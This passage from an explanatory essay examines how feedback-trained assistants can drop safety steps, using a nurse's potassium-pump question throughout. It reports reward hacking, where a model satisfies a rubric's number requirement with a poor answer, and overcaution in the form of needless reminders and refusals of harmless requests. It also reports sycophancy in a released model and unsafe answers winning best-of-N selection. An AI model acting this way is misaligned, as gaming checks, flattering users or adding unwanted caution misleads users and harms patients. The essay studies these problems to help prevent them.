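Someone also has to choose the limit, d. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy corresponds to setting d at the reference model's rate, so that training can't make the assistant worse. For potassium, that would leave the omission rate at 20%.

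### When the average looks safe

Suppose again that only 2% of the nurses are hurried, and that the reward model can tell who they are. Without any penalty, the assistant omits the reminder to do a second check for practically all of them and for about 3% of the others, or 5% overall. If the developer limits overall omissions to 3%, training can meet that limit with a λ of only 0.12 by cutting omissions among the unhurried nurses to 1%. The hurried nurses still almost never see the reminder. Even with a limit of 1%, they would miss it half the time.

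A separate limit for hurried users would solve this if the developer could identify them. Shapira and colleagues also consider a separate penalty for every prompt, but warn that this would take too many resources at scale and might not carry over to new prompts.

Researchers have found related weaknesses in limits on averages. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows that simulated robots can stay within a safety limit on average while a few of their runs go far beyond it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the plain average with one that the model should meet with high probability.

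In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs, so that severe harms must become rarer too. They trained seven versions of a small model, which differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the worst answers. The cost model classified 93% of answers from ordinary Safe RLHF as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the new versions. Three of the seven were less helpful than Safe RLHF. Because the same cost model had guided the training, a separate test with an independent AI judge is more informative. The gains in that test were small. One version that concentrates on the most harmful answers won 29% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest.

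This approach adds nothing if the cost is 1 for an omission and 0 otherwise, because the average then determines the whole distribution. It could help if the cost model graded omissions by severity, assigning a much higher cost to leaving out the potassium check than to leaving out a warning about a sore arm.

### Writing the step into a rubric

A cost model learns from examples what counts as unsafe. With a rubric, people write down the criteria, and another model usually checks each answer against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on checklist-style rubrics worked significantly better than training on marks from a rating scale. For the potassium question, one item could be "mentions an independent check of the pump by a second nurse". Narrow items like this should work better than a general mark for safety. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning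 for Language Models* (2026), a score for the whole answer may obscure which part failed, while yes-or-no checklists make evaluation more reliable.

Developers often add up the points for each item, which again lets an answer make up for a missed safety item with points earned elsewhere. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that answers meeting different criteria can then earn the same reward. Suppose a rubric gives five points for the correct rate, three for mentioning the second check and three for brevity. A correct, brief answer that omits the check earns eight points, the same as a correct answer that mentions the check but isn't brief. Yazdani and colleagues propose a better way of combining the items, but it still produces a single score. If the check is essential, the developer should make it a condition for earning any points.

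An assistant can also satisfy a rubric with a bad answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to use exactly five numbers in its answer. It did, but the answer scored 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same request without that condition. Across five small model set-ups, training on checkable requirements like this raised average compliance from 27 to 45 out of 100 but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A corrected reward, calibrated against reference answers, kept quality at 4.6 but raised compliance only to 35.

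An assistant trained on the potassium item could likewise learn to add "ask a second nurse to check" to every answer about a drug. To prevent that, the rubric needs to specify when the check is unnecessary and deduct points for including it in those cases. Writing these conditions requires clinical knowledge, and the rubric goes out of date whenever the hospital buys new pumps.

### Using votes to choose between answers

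A developer can stop using feedback as a direct reward and use it only to choose among answers that have passed a safety filter. Meta's second team similarly restricted its thumbs-up model to ranking. With this approach, feedback can't promote an answer the filter has rejected. But filters sometimes pass unsafe answers, and ranking by feedback can favor them.

Suppose the assistant writes N answers to the potassium question. A fifth of such answers omit the second check, and the filter catches 95% of the omissions, so 1% of all the answers are omissions that get through. In the worst case, the model trained on votes scores every one of them above every answer that includes the check. The chance that the chosen answer omits the check is then

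1 − 0.99^N

which is 4% for four answers, 8% for eight and 47% for 64. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that if unsafe answers dominate the highest scores among those that pass the filter, the chance of choosing one approaches certainty as N grows. This holds however rare the filter's errors are, so a better filter only means that it takes more answers to get there.

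Choosing at random among the answers that pass would keep the omission rate at about 1.2%, but it would ignore the votes. Wachi and colleagues suggest a compromise that limits how strongly the choice can favour high scores. They acknowledge that it can't remove omissions that have already passed the filter. Ranking does little harm, however, if nurses like a brief, well-worded reminder as much as no reminder.

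*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the assistant generates an answer, leaving the model unchanged. A developer who discovered a dangerous omission could then presumably tighten the limit without retraining the model.

Feedback can also show reviewers which answers to check. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a reviewer can find out what. If reviewers decide every change, a misguided vote can do little more than waste their time. But nurses upvote Answer A, so reviewers who read only complaints would never find it. They would also need to read a sample of popular answers to questions where a missing step could be dangerous.

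### Which reactions to learn from

Another option is to train on users' reactions but reject the unreliable ones. Such filtering can matter a lot, as Kongsilp's experiments with small models show. In the shopping task, models that learned each night only from attempts that had really succeeded rose from about 13 points out of 100 to 63 in two weeks. Models that judged their own attempts improved quickly at first but had fallen back to 27 by the end.

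Other models learned from the program that interpreted shoppers' reactions. With the version that mistook polite thanks for success, three of five models collapsed after the first night and never recovered. Across all versions, seven of 20 models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less.

Under the stricter version, the four models that had stayed above 50 for two weeks fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of what they learned from was wrong. They got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because earlier models with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks.

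In the customer-service task, where customers couldn't see the outcome, the larger model's completion rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% after a month of learning from their reactions. Learning from true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so customers' misleading thanks may explain only part of the drop.

These models are tiny, and most of what they learned about shopping was to complete a purchase. A few bad lessons would have far less effect on a large assistant trained on millions of examples. Kongsilp's main recommendation, to trust a verdict only when the user could check the result, still seems right for larger systems. A nurse can tell whether an answer was clear and whether the rate matches the ward's limit, so a vote on those points is useful, but one uneventful night doesn't show whether the second check was unnecessary. A developer could therefore discard votes between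 answers that differ mainly in a safety step.

This would work less well than it sounds. The developer needs to recognise those pairs, and Meta's attempt to filter out votes against refusals barely helped. The remaining votes can also have the same effect indirectly. If users prefer short answers about spreadsheets and dislike being asked about their holiday plans, the reward model may still score B lower because it is longer and asks a question.

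### Testing for omissions before release

Whichever method a developer uses, it can measure how often each new version omits safety steps and refuse to release any version whose rate exceeds a limit. In April 2025, the safety tests that could stop a release at OpenAI mostly concerned harm done by malicious users, not ordinary users such as a nurse asking about potassium. OpenAI later promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and it could extend that promise to cover missing safety steps.

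The test should use the pairs of hurried and calm questions described earlier. The hurried versions need abbreviations, missing context and demands for "just the rate". The hurried set and the calm set should each have to meet the limit on their own.

A small test can catch an assistant that omits the check 89% of the time, but confirming a low rate takes many more answers. If 300 independent answers contain no omissions, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. However, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 3,000 answers, the developer could allow up to 20 omissions with the same confidence, and that assistant would pass about nine times in ten. The developer needs this many answers for each type of question and each group of users, so it has to decide which steps are worth testing this thoroughly.

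The test also needs questions whose right answer contains no reminder, for example because the nurse has already said that a colleague is at the pump. Otherwise an assistant could pass by adding every reminder it knows. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses a similar problem, that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. Its method adds a second constraint against refusing safe prompts and detects refusals by their opening words, such as "I'm sorry". Needless reminders have no standard opening, so someone would have to judge them in context.

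A release test works only for steps somebody thought to include. It also becomes less informative if the developer trains on the same questions, because the assistant may learn to mention the second nurse only in those cases.

### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their assistants should behave, and these documents distinguish what users want now from what is good for them later. OpenAI says its document, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Under the 2025 versions, an assistant that thinks a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

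Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should consider users' deeper goals and wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and should not serve their short-term impulses when doing so harms their long-term interests. It should also care about people outside the conversation whom its actions affect. The constitution treats excessive caution, such as needless warnings, as a real drawback.

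Answer B seems to fit both documents. It gives the rate, mentions the check and leaves the nurse free to decide. The part of Anthropic's constitution about other people matters most here, because the patient is the one at risk. The nurse's own long-term interests would justify the reminder only to the extent that a mistake would harm the nurse.

Developers can write rubrics and tests from published rules, but the rules don't show how an assistant behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic model. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether its models met its stated goals.

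### When the safety step is the problem

A limit on which steps an assistant may omit protects every step on the developer's list, including useless ones. If the second check on a ward is only a glance from a tired colleague, an assistant that always recommends it helps preserve a bad rule. The nurses' votes might be the best sign that the rule needs changing, but the limit keeps those votes from having any effect. So a developer that overrides users' preferences about a step should record how often they object to it and have someone review it.

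Strict reminders can also drive people away. Suppose an assistant omits the check only 1% of the time, but 10% of its users tire of the reminders and switch to a chatbot that omits it 89% of the time. The omission rate across all the nurses would be 9.8%. With a milder assistant that omits the check 5% of the time and loses 2% of its users, the overall rate would be 6.7%. These figures are invented, but the survey in which half of the respondents had used unapproved tools for faster workflows suggests that some people would leave.

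A shorter step takes less time to read. "Second nurse to check pump rate" takes perhaps five seconds. With the earlier figures, each check prevents harm equivalent to six minutes and takes one minute, a net gain of five minutes. The reminder is worth its reading time if more than one nurse in 60 does the check because of it. Developers could test several wordings and keep the one that most often leads to a check, since checks done are better evidence of which wording works than user votes.

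By the same reasoning, a reminder that only rarely prevents a sore arm isn't worth the time it takes to read. An assistant that reserves reminders for drugs and doses that can kill will give people less reason to stop reading them. It shouldn't drop a reminder just because the user is in a hurry. It may still misjudge the risk when the conversation leaves out a fact such as a patient's failing kidneys.

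In an emergency, the order of the answer matters more than its length. Asking the nurse a question before giving the rate could delay treatment. Answer B gives the rate immediately, so the nurse can act on it and ignore the rest. An assistant could limit asking first to cases where the rate would be dangerous without the missing fact.

Some exceptions depend on local facts, and an employer is better placed to approve those than either the developer or a nurse in a hurry. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train for this, which treats the system prompt, which an employer could write, as a constraint and maximises how well the answer serves the user within it. Separate AI judge calls score compliance with the system prompt and usefulness to the user, and a penalty like λ rises whenever average compliance falls below a threshold. They report that both scores improved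 in five small models. In half of their examples, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, as it would if a nurse wanted "just the rate" on a ward that requires more.

A hospital could state in its system prompt that its pumps block rates above 10 millimoles an hour, and that the assistant needn't mention a second check for a specified group of infusions. A named pharmacist or senior nurse should approve the exception and give it an expiry date, so someone has to review the incident reports before renewing it.

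But an assistant trained to obey the employer will also obey bad instructions. A short-staffed hospital could write its usual shortcuts into the system prompt, and the assistant would omit the checks more reliably than if it had learned only from users' votes. The developer therefore needs to keep some checks that no employer can switch off, at least where an error could kill. Nurses who use personal accounts have no employer's system prompt, so they depend on the developer's defaults.
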